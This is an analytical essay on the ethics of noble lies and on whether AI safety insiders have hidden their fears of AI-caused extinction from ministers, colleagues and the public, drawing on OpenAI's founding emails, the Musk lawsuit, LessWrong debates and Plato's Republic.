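# The noble lie, esoteric morality and concealment by AI safety insiders

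## What it means to hide a belief for other people's good

A noble lie is a falsehood told to people for their own good or the common good. The phrase comes from Plato's *Republic*, in which the rulers of an ideal city teach its citizens a founding myth. An esoteric morality is one that, by its own standard, some people ought not to learn or believe. Its best-known defender, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, argued that an act can be right only because it is secret. Both ideas bear on AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm. AI safety insiders are people in the field, in AI companies or in AI policy who have knowledge, plans or access that others lack. An insider may believe something frightening and decide that citizens, officials or even colleagues should not hear it.

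Suppose a policy adviser thinks that AI has a one in five chance of ending human life. A minister about to draft the government's AI programme asks her what he should worry about. She tells him about voice-cloning fraud and clerks losing their jobs. Everything she says is true, but she doesn't mention extinction. She thinks he would dismiss her as a crank if she did, whereas a minister who worries about fraud may at least pass a law requiring AI companies to test their systems.

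### Did the adviser lie?

By the usual definition, the adviser did not lie. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Mahon, 2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives four conditions for a lie on the traditional view: someone makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner lies when he tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, because he thinks this is untrue, even though the comrade turns out to be there. So if the adviser had told the minister that AI could never kill everyone, she would have lied even if AI later proved harmless. An alarmist who is sincerely wrong about the danger is not lying.

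To withhold a belief is to keep it to oneself without asserting anything false. If the minister had asked only for a briefing on fraud and she had given him one, she would only have withheld her view of extinction. He would have been ignorant of her view, not mistaken about it. Mahon illustrates the difference with two people, one who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is and one who wrongly thinks it is Riga.

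The adviser used misleading emphasis, which means saying only true things, chosen so that the hearer forms a false picture. Philosophers also call this paltering. In a stock example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. The adviser's list works the same way. The minister asked what to worry about, heard about fraud and jobs, and will naturally conclude that the adviser fears nothing much worse. If he asks, "Is there anything bigger than that?", she has to tell him, refuse to answer, or lie.

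The adviser thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, which makes it harder to say when she is lying. Suppose he asks, "Will AI kill us all?" and she says no. She thinks that answer is probably true, so on the traditional definition she may not be lying. Some philosophers would say she is. Seana Shiffrin, whom Mahon quotes, holds that people lie when they assert without qualification a claim they are agnostic about. Thomas Carson would count an assertion that the speaker believes is probably false, which does not cover the adviser's answer. But if she says the danger is negligible, she is lying on every account, because she does not believe it is.

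Others would say she lied even on the original facts. Connor Leahy, who founded an AI safety company, and a co-author who signs as Gabe wrote a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can. They complain that many people in AI safety privately want AI progress to stop but publicly ask for something milder. They count hiding one's beliefs as lying whenever it predictably leads people to believe false things, whatever the intention. A commenter answered that hardly anyone uses the word that way, and that "mislead" would have made the same point without loading the argument. Some philosophers and psychologists also count withholding as lying when the aim is to deceive. But that erases the distinction between lying and deceiving, which is worth keeping. Joseph Ellin, in a passage from the University of Arkansas' *Joseph Ellin's Definition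 of Lying*, uses "lie" only for statements the speaker believes are false. He uses "deception" for misleading truths, for actions that convey a false impression, and for deliberate withholding that leads someone to a false conclusion. On his usage the adviser deceived the minister without lying to him, which seems right.

It doesn't follow that the adviser's silence was much better than a lie, since the minister is left with the same false picture either way. Lies are usually considered worse because a liar invites trust in her word while betraying it, and the lawyer Charles Fried described a lie as a promise made and broken at once. Mary made John no such promise about Valentino, but an adviser is paid to tell ministers what she thinks they need to know, so her silence breaks a commitment that came with the job.

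### What she hid, and from whom

The adviser hid a factual estimate, one in five. She might also have hidden an aim. Perhaps she wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI altogether, and she backs the testing law because it would create an agency that could later order a halt. Or she might have hidden a moral principle, such as the belief that misleading officials is right when human survival is at stake.

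Hiding an estimate, an aim or a principle does different kinds of damage. If she hides an estimate, the minister can still get one from somebody else, and he can weigh her evidence once he hears of it. If she hides an aim, he doesn't know what she is recruiting him for. Asking for less than one wants is not in itself dishonest, though. The commenter who answered Leahy and Gabe gave the example of someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because $15 can pass. That is ordinary politics as long as the campaigner doesn't deny the preference for $20 elsewhere. A hidden principle harms the minister most, because it bears on everything else she tells him. If he knew that she thought deception permissible for the sake of survival, he would have to reconsider every assurance she had given him, including the ones about fraud.

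It also matters who the belief is hidden from. Voters cannot hold the government to account for ignoring its advisers' fears if they don't know what those fears are. Officials have powers that the public lacks and can ask for a second opinion, but only if they know there is something to ask about. Colleagues have usually contributed their own work to a shared project on the understanding that they know what it is for. Insiders often tell these groups different things. The adviser might say "one in five" to other safety people but not to the minister. Or she might be frank with the minister about the danger but hide from her colleagues that she intends to trade away their favourite policy.

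### Why she might think she had to

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and utilitarianism is the version that counts only well-being. On deontological views, by contrast, some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong at least partly because of what they are, whatever follows from them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, a classical utilitarian cares about a broken promise only because of its later effects on people. The same is true of a lie. Some consequentialists also hold that false belief is bad in itself, so there is always something bad about deceiving someone, even if nobody suffers. This gives them a reason not to lie, but a large enough benefit outweighs it.

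Because nobody knows the consequences in advance, a consequentialist usually decides by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better to take it. If the values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected value of 4.4 and taking it has a value of 4, so it is better to leave it. The right choice therefore depends on how much better some outcomes are than others, as well as on their order.

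Human survival outweighs everything else in such a sum. Suppose the adviser thinks that the testing law would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from 20% to 19%, and that it has an even chance of passing if she talks only about fraud and jobs. That is an expected cut of 0.5 points. If she tells the minister what she really believes, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he takes it seriously and forces through a stricter law, which would cut the risk by three points, and a 90% chance that he dismisses her and passes nothing. That is an expected cut of 0.3 points. Concealment therefore cuts the expected risk by a further 0.2 points, which is sixteen million expected lives in a population of about eight billion. On these numbers she will think that the minister's mistaken impression is trivial by comparison, that candour is self-indulgent, and that concealment is her duty.

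People who count future generations get much larger figures. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even small reductions in existential risk (the risk of losing humanity's entire future) have enormous expected value. He put the loss at more than 10^16 lives, which he called a conservative estimate. On that figure, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point would save more than a hundred million lives in expectation. The philosopher Thorstad argues that such estimates are inflated. In *Summary*, a digest of one of Thorstad's papers, Harris gives the conclusion that if the risks are severe, reducing them is important but not overwhelmingly so, and that the case for reducing them is stronger when the risk is lower.

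The higher the risk in every century, the less it is worth to cut this century's risk by a given fraction. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog values cutting this century's risk by a fraction f at fv/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk in each century. The formula follows if, for example, r is the same in every century and the first century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is then v/r². Cutting the risk by a fraction f adds fr to the chance of getting through, and fr × v/r² = fv/r. At the adviser's own figure of 20%, even abolishing this century's risk is worth at most five times the value of this century, because humanity would probably die out in a later century anyway.

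That is a good reply to Bostrom's multiplier if the danger recurs, but someone who sees AI as a single danger followed by safer centuries will reject that assumption. Either way, the reply doesn't help the minister, because the adviser's sixteen million are people alive now and her conclusion doesn't depend on future generations.

The weak point is the assumed 10% chance that the minister would listen. If the chance is 20%, candour is worth 0.6 points and beats concealment; the break-even is one in six. The case for deceiving him therefore depends on the adviser's guess about how he would react to something she has never told him. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, describes a relevant case in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests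 to speak their minds, and the boldest they managed was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it might start within three years. This is one anecdote from a man with a book on the subject to promote, and some of Soares's critics suspect that officials say such things to please their listeners. Still, the guests appear to have made the same calculation as the adviser and underestimated the chance that the official would listen.

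The method is also open to doubt. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the entry on rivals to expected utility, lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among the challenges to the theory. The adviser's calculation comes close to involving both. Her "one in five" is a degree of confidence, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against.

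Consequentialism also doesn't require an adviser to calculate whether deceiving someone would do more good than telling the truth. Most consequentialists offer their principle as the standard that makes acts right, and leave open how people should make decisions. Similarly, an investor who judges success by total return may do best by buying an index fund and not thinking about it again. Utilitarians regularly argue that most people in most circumstances shouldn't calculate, because they make serious mistakes. Sidgwick suggested that an elite who calculate better might be an exception, which could be used to justify deception. But an adviser who works alone, can't consult the person she is deceiving, and would find the honest conversation embarrassing is a poor candidate for that exception. She could be a thorough consequentialist and still have a policy of telling ministers the truth.

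### For his good or for hers

So far the adviser has meant well. If she kept quiet about extinction because her consultancy has AI companies among its clients, most people would call it corruption rather than a noble lie.

Benevolent deception comes in several kinds. A doctor who tells a dying patient something comforting deceives the patient for the patient's own sake. The adviser deceives the minister for everybody's sake, his included, rather than to comfort him. Linguists who study the term "white lie" reserve it for harmless untruths. They exclude lies that people think a higher good justifies but that have too great an effect on what the hearer knows, such as lying to the Gestapo about where a Jew is hiding. The adviser's deception is one of these more serious lies, though the minister is not a persecutor and may well be on her side.

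The adviser's behavior hardly reveals her motive. A selfless adviser protects her credibility and her access to the minister because she needs them to get the testing law passed, while a selfish one protects them because she likes having them, but both tell him the same things. Leahy and Gabe call it lying for personal gain whenever someone misleads people in order to gain influence and power. This is too broad, since influence can be a means to something decent, and a person who would resign tomorrow if it helped is not in it for herself. But they are right that "I need the influence to do good" proves nothing, because both advisers would say it and both have already shown that they will shade the truth when it suits their purpose. The adviser may not know her own motive. Soares thinks most of this silence is cowardice, in which case it is meant neither for other people's good nor for personal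 gain.

An outsider can look for evidence of her motive by asking whether her silence ever harmed her own interests, whether it lasted after she left the job and had no access to lose, and whether she was just as discreet about dangers unrelated to her clients. None of this is conclusive, but someone judging her can still examine what she did without knowing her motive.

### What a judge has to ask

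Six questions remain, and the order matters.

1. What did she hide, and from whom? If it turns out that she told the minister about extinction in a memo last year, there is little left to judge. If she hid an estimate, the case is different from one in which she hid a principle.
2. Which precedent does it resemble? Plato's rulers teach a false story; Sidgwick's concern is acts, and the reasons for them, that must stay secret to be right. An argument against one may miss the other.
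3. Who decides, and who bears the risk? The adviser chose alone. If she is wrong, the minister and the people he governs pay for it.
4. Could she defend it openly? She might try announcing the rule that advisers may keep their worst fears from ministers who would react badly. If the rule stops working the moment ministers hear of it, she has something to explain.
5. Do its factual premises hold? These are her one in five and, just as important, her forecast of what he would do with it. This question comes after the two before it because they apply even if she has her facts right, and because an expert who gets to start with the facts may never reach the question of whether the decision was hers to make.
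6. What would discovery cost? Her sum had no line for the day the minister finds out, or for what he would then make of the next adviser who comes to warn him.

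## Establish what AI safety insiders have hidden, and from whom

We know the adviser's private estimate because she is fictional, but real insiders' private views are harder to establish. Outsiders usually learn what insiders withheld when a lawsuit uncovers old emails or when colleagues fall out, and somebody nearly always disputes the account.

### Openness as a way to recruit

The best-documented case is an email from 2016. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had recently founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory, and they were giving interviews in praise of open-sourcing AI, or letting anyone read the research and use the code. Someone outside the company wrote to Musk that openness would not solve the safety problem and might make the danger worse. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and the others that it would make sense to be less open as they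 got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in a post that Sutskever co-wrote, responding to a lawsuit in which Musk accused the company of abandoning its mission. The date of the email comes from Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). OpenAI's post replaces the end of the quoted sentence, after "science", with an ellipsis. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* gives the rest, from the copies of the emails that OpenAI released. Sutskever added that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

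On an innocent reading, a young laboratory shares its work because that attracts good people, and shares less later because the work has become dangerous. Sutskever may have told every candidate as much. On the other reading, researchers who chose OpenAI because it published its work were relying on a policy that its chief scientist already expected to drop, and he would have hidden that aim from colleagues. The interviews in praise of openness would then be misleading in their emphasis, but they still wouldn't be lies, since OpenAI did mean to share its work for the time being. The email is excellent evidence of what Sutskever thought and Musk accepted, but it doesn't show what the recruits heard.

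Musk also wanted the laboratory to sound richer than it was. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, and Musk wrote that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. According to OpenAI, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. If Musk meant the guarantee when he gave it, the $1 billion figure was exaggerated but had some backing. OpenAI released this email while it was fighting Musk in court, so it had a strong reason to choose emails that made him look bad.

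The lawsuit also revealed suspicions among the founders. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman in September 2017 that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement. They thought he might have a hidden aim and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do.

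Sutskever was less direct later. He testified at the trial in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. The document he produced was 52 pages long. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board voted to do so in November 2023. He thought Altman's conduct was bad for any grand goal, including creating safe AGI. He kept this from Altman, which is not very remarkable, because the board had asked for the document and boards normally keep such investigations from the chief executive.

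Some outsiders suspected the directors of a further motive. In the days after the firing, a commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety field debates, gave a 20–25% chance that members of the effective altruism (EA) movement had removed Altman to gain control of OpenAI, perhaps to merge it with its rival Anthropic, and that the accusations of lying would come to nothing. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors met Anthropic after the firing about a merger that would have let it take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "not excited" about it. But a meeting after the firing isn't evidence of a plan before it, and Sutskever testified that the lying was real.

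Musk complained that he had given generously to a charity that Altman and Brockman then turned into a business behind his back. OpenAI replied that he had supported a for-profit arm and sued only because he couldn't control the company. Musk admitted knowing about early discussions of a for-profit, but said that Altman had reassured him. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about money and the charity's mission, so the verdict doesn't show what recruits knew about openness.

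People also suspect insiders of sounding the alarm in public to serve a private interest. *Elon Musk's courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week* (Delouya, Gold and Maruf, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, questioned Musk about a public letter he signed in 2023, which called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Savitt asked whether Musk had disclosed when he signed it that he had started his own AI company. The question doesn't prove that Musk hid this, but a pause at the frontier gives a newcomer time to catch up, so readers of the letter had reason to want to know. The judge seems to have had a similar thought. Before the jury came in, Musk's lawyer said that "we could all die" because of AI, and she refused to let him repeat it in front of the jurors, especially since his client had founded a for-profit AI company.

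### Wanting a halt and asking for less

Leahy and Gabe's complaint about insiders who hide their wish for a halt also appeared on LessWrong in October 2023. Gabe is Gabriel Alfour, who worked with Connor Leahy at Leahy's company, Conjecture. According to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023), they kept hearing that it would be great if progress stopped, but it won't, so it is better to push for something achievable. The people making this argument added that anyone who admits to wanting a halt will sound extreme and lose the credibility needed to get the achievable thing, so one should be tactical about what one says while avoiding outright lies.

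Leahy and Alfour's main example is the responsible scaling policy, in which an AI company sets out in advance what safeguards it will add, or when it will stop, as its models become more dangerous. They say that many people loudly endorsed these policies while privately believing that a saner world would already have stopped, and that carrying on means a more than 10% chance that everyone dies. On this account, insiders hid their wish to stop and their estimate of the risk from almost everybody, including officials and other campaigners. Leahy and Alfour say this hurt them too, because people kept telling them that most of the field disagreed with them.

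They singled out Paul Christiano for his silence. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had promoted responsible scaling policies. Christiano replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often says that the risk would be lower if the world could coordinate to build AI later and more slowly, but he usually adds that this looks costly and politically difficult, and that he expects it to take clearer evidence of danger. The record supports him at least on the danger, because he had stated his estimates publicly. That same autumn Control AI, a campaign that opposed responsible scaling policies, sent a truck round Parliament Square in London playing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% and the overall chance of doom at 50%.

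Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disclosed that he is friendly with many of the groups the post criticises, and called it misleading and unnecessarily adversarial. His main objection was that Leahy and Alfour got the hidden belief wrong by conflating a pause on training bigger models with a halt to all AI progress, including chips and algorithms. He doubted that a pause would help much, and thought a halt would mean something like asking Nvidia and TSMC, which design and manufacture most advanced AI chips, to mostly shut down. He said many of the accused think policies short of a pause could bring the risk below 10%. He roughly estimated the risk at the time at 35%, and thought good scaling policies enforced by a regulator could bring it below 5%, partly by forcing a stop where one was needed. So someone can be very frightened of AI and still not call for a halt, without hiding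 anything.

Seth Herd, another commenter, said most serious AI safety people he hears from think that we should shut it all down, that we can't, and that trying and failing might make extinction more likely, so they don't know what to advocate. That describes confusion rather than concealment. But Greenblatt's defence doesn't cover ARC's presentation of its scaling policy as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Joe Collman objected that ARC had made no argument that the middle ground was safer, and that this gave readers a completely wrong impression. Greenblatt eventually agreed that ARC should have said the conclusion wasn't obvious.

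Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, showed how little an insider need lose by being candid. He wrote publicly that if he had a magic button that would stop all progress towards AGI for 50 years, he would press it, but that he didn't want governments to enact a generic pause because he thought it would be bad policy. He argued that scientists helped the climate cause by saying that warming was a real risk, and that people hurt it by pressing scientists to endorse "degrowth" as well. However, he rejected the demand that everyone else in his position should have to be as open about their views.

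Leahy and Alfour also accused people they didn't name. One of the two later reported that a critic had told him outright that he would keep withholding his most relevant opinions from the public. A commenter called simeon_c, who had talked to many AI policy and safety people, said the pattern Leahy and Alfour described was very common. All this testimony comes from one side of a quarrel, and most of it is anonymous. It is enough to believe that some people reason the way Leahy and Alfour describe, since it's a very natural way to reason. It isn't enough to say how many, and the one man they accused by name had a good answer.

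The accusers had concealed things too. Control AI ran its truck anonymously. Eric Neyman, who worked for Christiano at ARC, asked Leahy and Alfour whether they were connected with it. Peter Barnett then noticed that since 18 October the campaign's website had added the name of its director, Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture. Daniel Filan defended the campaigners, arguing that people can have good reasons to criticise anonymously. Alfour had also once asked LessWrong to delete several comments critical of OpenAI under an OpenAI employee's post. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, refused. He and Alfour later discussed the episode publicly in *Epistemic range of motion and LessWrong moderation*. Habryka says Alfour feared the criticism would make diplomacy with OpenAI harder, which is the kind of reasoning that Alfour's post condemns. None of this shows that the post was wrong, and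 a former Conjecture employee who complained of the company's habit of misleading omissions also thought the post contained an important truth.

### Bioweapons first, takeover later

The fictional adviser talked about voice-cloning fraud. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed a number of policy people while evaluating grants, described a real version under Leahy and Alfour's post. He wrote that people in AI governance promote regulation by arguing that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons. They do believe in that danger, but he thinks most of them worry more that AI systems will take over, possibly killing everyone, and that they leave this out because the weapons argument is easier to defend and easier for officials to take seriously.

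Tyre called himself far from the action, admitted that some of the people involved would deny being more worried about takeover, and allowed that they might be right that candour would discredit them. He had heard at least one second-hand story of an effective altruist in Washington who had "come out" as seriously concerned about takeover and lost standing for it. He was still uneasy that officials who might act were talking to advisers who thought AI could transform the world within a few years and weren't telling them. He argued that if fifty people from well-known institutions said openly that they put the risk of extinction above 10%, the concern would stop sounding weird.

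The former Conjecture employee just mentioned, OliviaJ, gives a first-hand account in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with Habryka. She had since moved to Washington. She used to complain about secrecy much as Leahy and Alfour do, but had become more sympathetic to it. She said she was often tempted to mention her fear of extinction only briefly and then concentrate on whatever was easiest to explain and still true, usually misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries. Takeover takes a long time to explain, and there are many steps between it and the policy she wants an official to adopt. She had heard second-hand of one congressional office that took a visitor less seriously after the visitor brought up extinction.

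This is a weaker concealment than the adviser's, because an official can follow up even a brief mention. But OliviaJ saw a second problem, which she called a missing mood. AI governance people tell officials that AI has immense potential and immense risks, and that policy should balance innovation against safety. They may mean every word, but they don't sound like people who think everyone might die, so an official who hears them has no reason to do anything unusual. She wasn't sure what to do about this, since sounding grave sometimes gets people laughed at and dismissed.

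Some insiders also discouraged others from speaking openly. Tyre found that established policy people worried about newcomers "poisoning the well" by pitching an idea badly to congressional staff, who would then associate it with amateurs. He thought this was a real effect, and that one result was pressure on everyone to say the same moderate things. Habryka recalled that over about five years, governance people were the loudest voices telling others to talk less about existential risk in public and to stay out of the media. According to simeon_c, one of the most senior people in the field called the 2023 pause letter stupid on the eve of its publication, because it would make later policy work harder. But at least one person told Tyre that a new advocacy group should not coordinate its message with that person's organisation.

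Habryka thinks this caution set the field back at least a year. Politicians began to act after a series of public warnings in 2023, including the pause letter. He concedes that ChatGPT, released in late 2022, may have made people willing to listen, and that anyone who raised the subject earlier might have been laughed at. OliviaJ leaned towards this second explanation. Nobody can test whether speaking out in 2021 would have worked, so the evidence that the silence was a tactical mistake is about as thin as the evidence that it was necessary.

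### "I don't know"

Tyre and others defend leaving things out by saying that insiders would answer honestly if asked directly. Habryka's counterexample was an answer that Jason Matheny gave at a Senate committee hearing in 2023. Matheny is the head of RAND, a research institute that advises the American government. Senator Peters mentioned catastrophic projections about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked what risk it posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. In Habryka's slightly paraphrased transcript, Matheny says that he doesn't know, that it is a really difficult question, and that whether AGI is nearer or farther than people think, there are useful things to do now, such as third-party tests and controls on the supply of computing power.

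Habryka thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs, and added that Matheny had a reputation as one of the more open people in the field. If even he wouldn't say it when asked, we can't rely much on the promise of honest answers. Arthur Conmy watched the video and disagreed. He argued that Peters had finished by asking how fast things were going and when the challenges might arrive, so Matheny was sincerely answering a question about timing. Ben Pace replied that the question was also about whether an apocalypse was possible. Peters had used the word "apocalyptic", and the two witnesses before Matheny had responded to it and more or less dismissed the possibility. Pace thought Matheny had avoided answering, which is hiding rather than lying. Conmy then mostly agreed, though he still denied that anyone had asked Matheny directly.

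The charge is weakest on what Matheny believed. Tyre said explicitly that he was assuming Matheny broadly accepted the standard arguments for extinction risk, in which case the answer was at best misleading. Nobody in the argument cited a statement from Matheny giving his private estimate. And "I don't know" can be literally true of someone who puts the risk at one in five, or at one in a hundred. Hubinger was disappointed in the answer but thought that calling it a lie was a stretch.

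If he was worried, "I don't know" was still a poor answer. Two witnesses had just dismissed the danger, and a senator who heard the third, an expert, say he didn't know would reasonably have concluded that he had nothing to add. Tyre drafted a better answer for him, which said that forecasting is very difficult and he couldn't speak with confidence, but that his best guess after years of following the subject was that the catastrophic concerns were credible. That answer admits just as much uncertainty while giving the senator an expert's judgment.

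### Is leaving it out a lie?

Most of these people disagree less about what happened than about what to call it. Leahy and Alfour count hiding one's beliefs as lying, but one of them later softened the accusation, explaining that lies can be justified, for instance to a murderer asking where a friend is hiding, and that a "liar" is only someone who regularly lies in this sense and may stop after changing jobs.

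Neyman, who kept to the ordinary meaning, objected to the broad one because two sides can't reason together once one treats the other's statements as calculated moves. He said an accusation of bad faith therefore needs very strong evidence. Filan offered a counterexample. He takes an iron supplement once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so people predictably assume that he doesn't take one, but no sane person would say he had lied to them. He suggested that the definition needed to draw on the work of Paul Grice, the philosopher of language who observed that people in conversation expect each other to say what is relevant.

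Grice's point separates the cases better than either side's definition does. Silence misleads when the hearer is entitled to think that the speaker would have spoken. Nobody expects to hear about Filan's supplements, so nobody infers anything from his silence about them. A minister who asks an adviser what to worry about expects to hear the worst, and so draws conclusions from what the adviser leaves out. By this test, a researcher who never mentions extinction in a talk about chip design misleads nobody. Matheny's answer is a close case, but it was misleading if he had a view, because a senator had just asked for it.

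Tyre says that not volunteering a fear is normal in politics, but that answering a direct question in a way that implies a smaller fear than one has is a lie. This rule is easy to apply, but it puts the burden on the person who knows least. An official who has only heard about bioweapons may never think to ask about takeover. Collman's suggestion deals with this better. He thinks there is something like a duty to speak up when a matter is unusually important, though he would use different words for failing in that duty and for stating a falsehood. On that view the policy staff haven't lied, but any who do fear takeover more have still done something wrong.

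### Friends who ask not to be mentioned

Some insiders hide their connections. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka was sympathetic to people who found extinction too hard to explain, but much less sympathetic to people who asked others not to mention their links to effective altruism or their beliefs about existential risk. He had heard from a number of effective altruists in Washington that people recruited friends from the movement into important policy positions, asked them to play down how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked. OliviaJ had a milder experience with AI governance people outside Washington, who told her a few times that they would play down their friendship if anyone asked, and wanted her to do the same. This made her sad and frustrated, because honesty would look like disloyalty.

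The reason is stigma. Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's most celebrated donors, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in 2022 in a huge fraud. Journalists who find an effective altruist in a policy job tend to mention FTX and nothing else about the movement. OliviaJ thought some of the stigma was unfair, such as the idea that the movement serves billionaires' selfish interests, and some was deserved, including for its entanglement with AI companies. Her rule was to be honest about one's connections when asked, never ask others to play them down, and otherwise feel free not to mention them.

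Habryka wanted a higher bar for concealment. He would help friends hide things from an authoritarian regime, or hide that someone is gay from people who would treat them badly for it, because the people being deceived would do something quite unreasonable with the truth. He didn't think it was enough for an insider to consider the public's worries and decide they were mistaken. He also thought FTX had given outsiders a very good reason to want to know who was connected to whom. Bankman-Fried had been good at influencing regulation in Washington, and Habryka couldn't tell Bankman-Fried's methods apart from those other effective altruists were using. This argument is hard to answer because it doesn't depend on any particular insider doing anything wrong.

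The evidence is a conversation in which two people described what they saw and heard. They edited and published it themselves. Habryka named almost no one. He said he had made too many promises of confidentiality to write a fuller account, and that he expected one to make him a lot of enemies. Politico had by then published two articles about effective altruists' influence in Washington. Both speakers were glad of the articles, though OliviaJ wished the people concerned had disclosed that influence first.

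Mollie Gleiberman made a related charge in a 2023 paper on strategic ambiguity. She argued that effective altruism talks to newcomers mostly about helping the world's poor, while its core is occupied with AI and other threats to humanity's future. An obvious reply is that every movement begins with its easiest ideas, and that newcomers aren't deceived if they can read the rest whenever they like. The strength of that reply depends on what happens when they ask. One person who had spent years recruiting for a secret research programme concerned with AI risk wrote on LessWrong that he hadn't had even the most basic information about it himself. He trusted a friend, who trusted Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to spread the fear of AI takeover. The people he approached presumably knew that the programme was secret, but they may not have known how little their recruiter knew about it.

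### Is it routine?

In November 2025, LessWrong users argued about whether such concealment was typical. One had written that he would be proud of the AI safety community as long as it held itself to high standards of integrity and honour. Another replied that it didn't have particularly much of either. When asked to rank it against nine other groups, including political parties, religions and the American military, he said that a person dealing with the AI safety community was more likely to meet someone actively plotting to mislead them than with almost any of the others. He thought only the AI companies and the military called for more paranoia, and said about half the community worked for AI companies anyway. He said members of the other groups don't regularly make extensive plans to change what other people believe, which seemed routine in AI safety.

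A contributor with ten years in the community replied that he didn't think he had ever seen this. His own organisation did plan how to explain AI risk to policymakers, and ran many test sessions to find out what confused people, but it aimed to communicate what its staff actually believed, including their doubts. The critic said he had roughly this in mind, except that most people drop the aim of communicating what they actually believe. As examples he gave FTX and Leverage Research, a secretive group with ties to the community. The contributor pointed out that both were notorious outliers, and the critic agreed he hadn't established that they were representative.

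That concession greatly weakens the word "routine". The remaining evidence is an experienced insider's impression and the contrary impression of somebody equally experienced, and each had an explanation for why the other was wrong. The critic suggested that honest people stay out of the rooms where the planning happens, and that they define the community to exclude the AI companies, where much of that planning goes on. The first suggestion is plausible but can't be checked from outside. The second matters more than it seems, because the claim is easier to believe of a field that includes Altman and Bankman-Fried, both on the critic's list, than of a few hundred researchers.

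Planning what to say is also not wrong in itself. Anyone who wants a minister to understand a difficult danger has to think about what will confuse him, and test sessions are a good way to find out. Planning becomes wrong when the planner is content for the minister to end up believing something the planner thinks is false. A third contributor suspected that people often mislead others without meaning to. Some people knowingly use misleading claims because safety is so important, he wrote, but more people notice that a claim is useful, stop questioning it, and end up believing it. If he is right, some insiders who gave outsiders a false picture had come to believe it themselves.

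## Compare the concealment with Plato's noble lie

Plato hoped his rulers would come to believe their own falsehood, as some insiders apparently have. In the *Republic*, which he wrote in the fourth century BC, Socrates and his friends design a perfectly just city to find out what justice is. A few rulers govern it, soldiers called auxiliaries defend it, and farmers and craftsmen keep it supplied. The rulers and auxiliaries are together called the guardians. After describing how to bring up the guardians, Socrates proposes telling the whole city a lie.

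Both defenders and critics of deception by an elite often cite this lie. But Plato also discusses who may lie and when, and he describes a second, much nastier deception. Scholars cite the *Republic* by the page numbers of a Renaissance edition, so 414b is the same place in every translation.

### Lies as medicine

*The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'* (Barney 2022) lists the three situations in which Socrates says a lie can be useful (382c–d). We may lie to enemies. We may also lie to a friend who is about to do something bad out of madness or folly, as we might give him a drug. The standard example, from the opening of the *Republic*, is a man who lent you his weapons, has since gone mad, and wants them back. Finally, we may invent stories about the distant past, since nobody knows what happened, as long as we make them as much like the truth as we can.

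The adviser who talks to the minister about fraud might say that he is the foolish friend, but she hasn't seen him do anything foolish and only predicts that he would if she told him about extinction. She might say instead that nobody knows the future any better than the distant past, so one story is as good as another. But Socrates wants the story to be as close to the truth as the teller can make it. Her own best account of the future includes a one in five chance that everyone dies, and she left that out.

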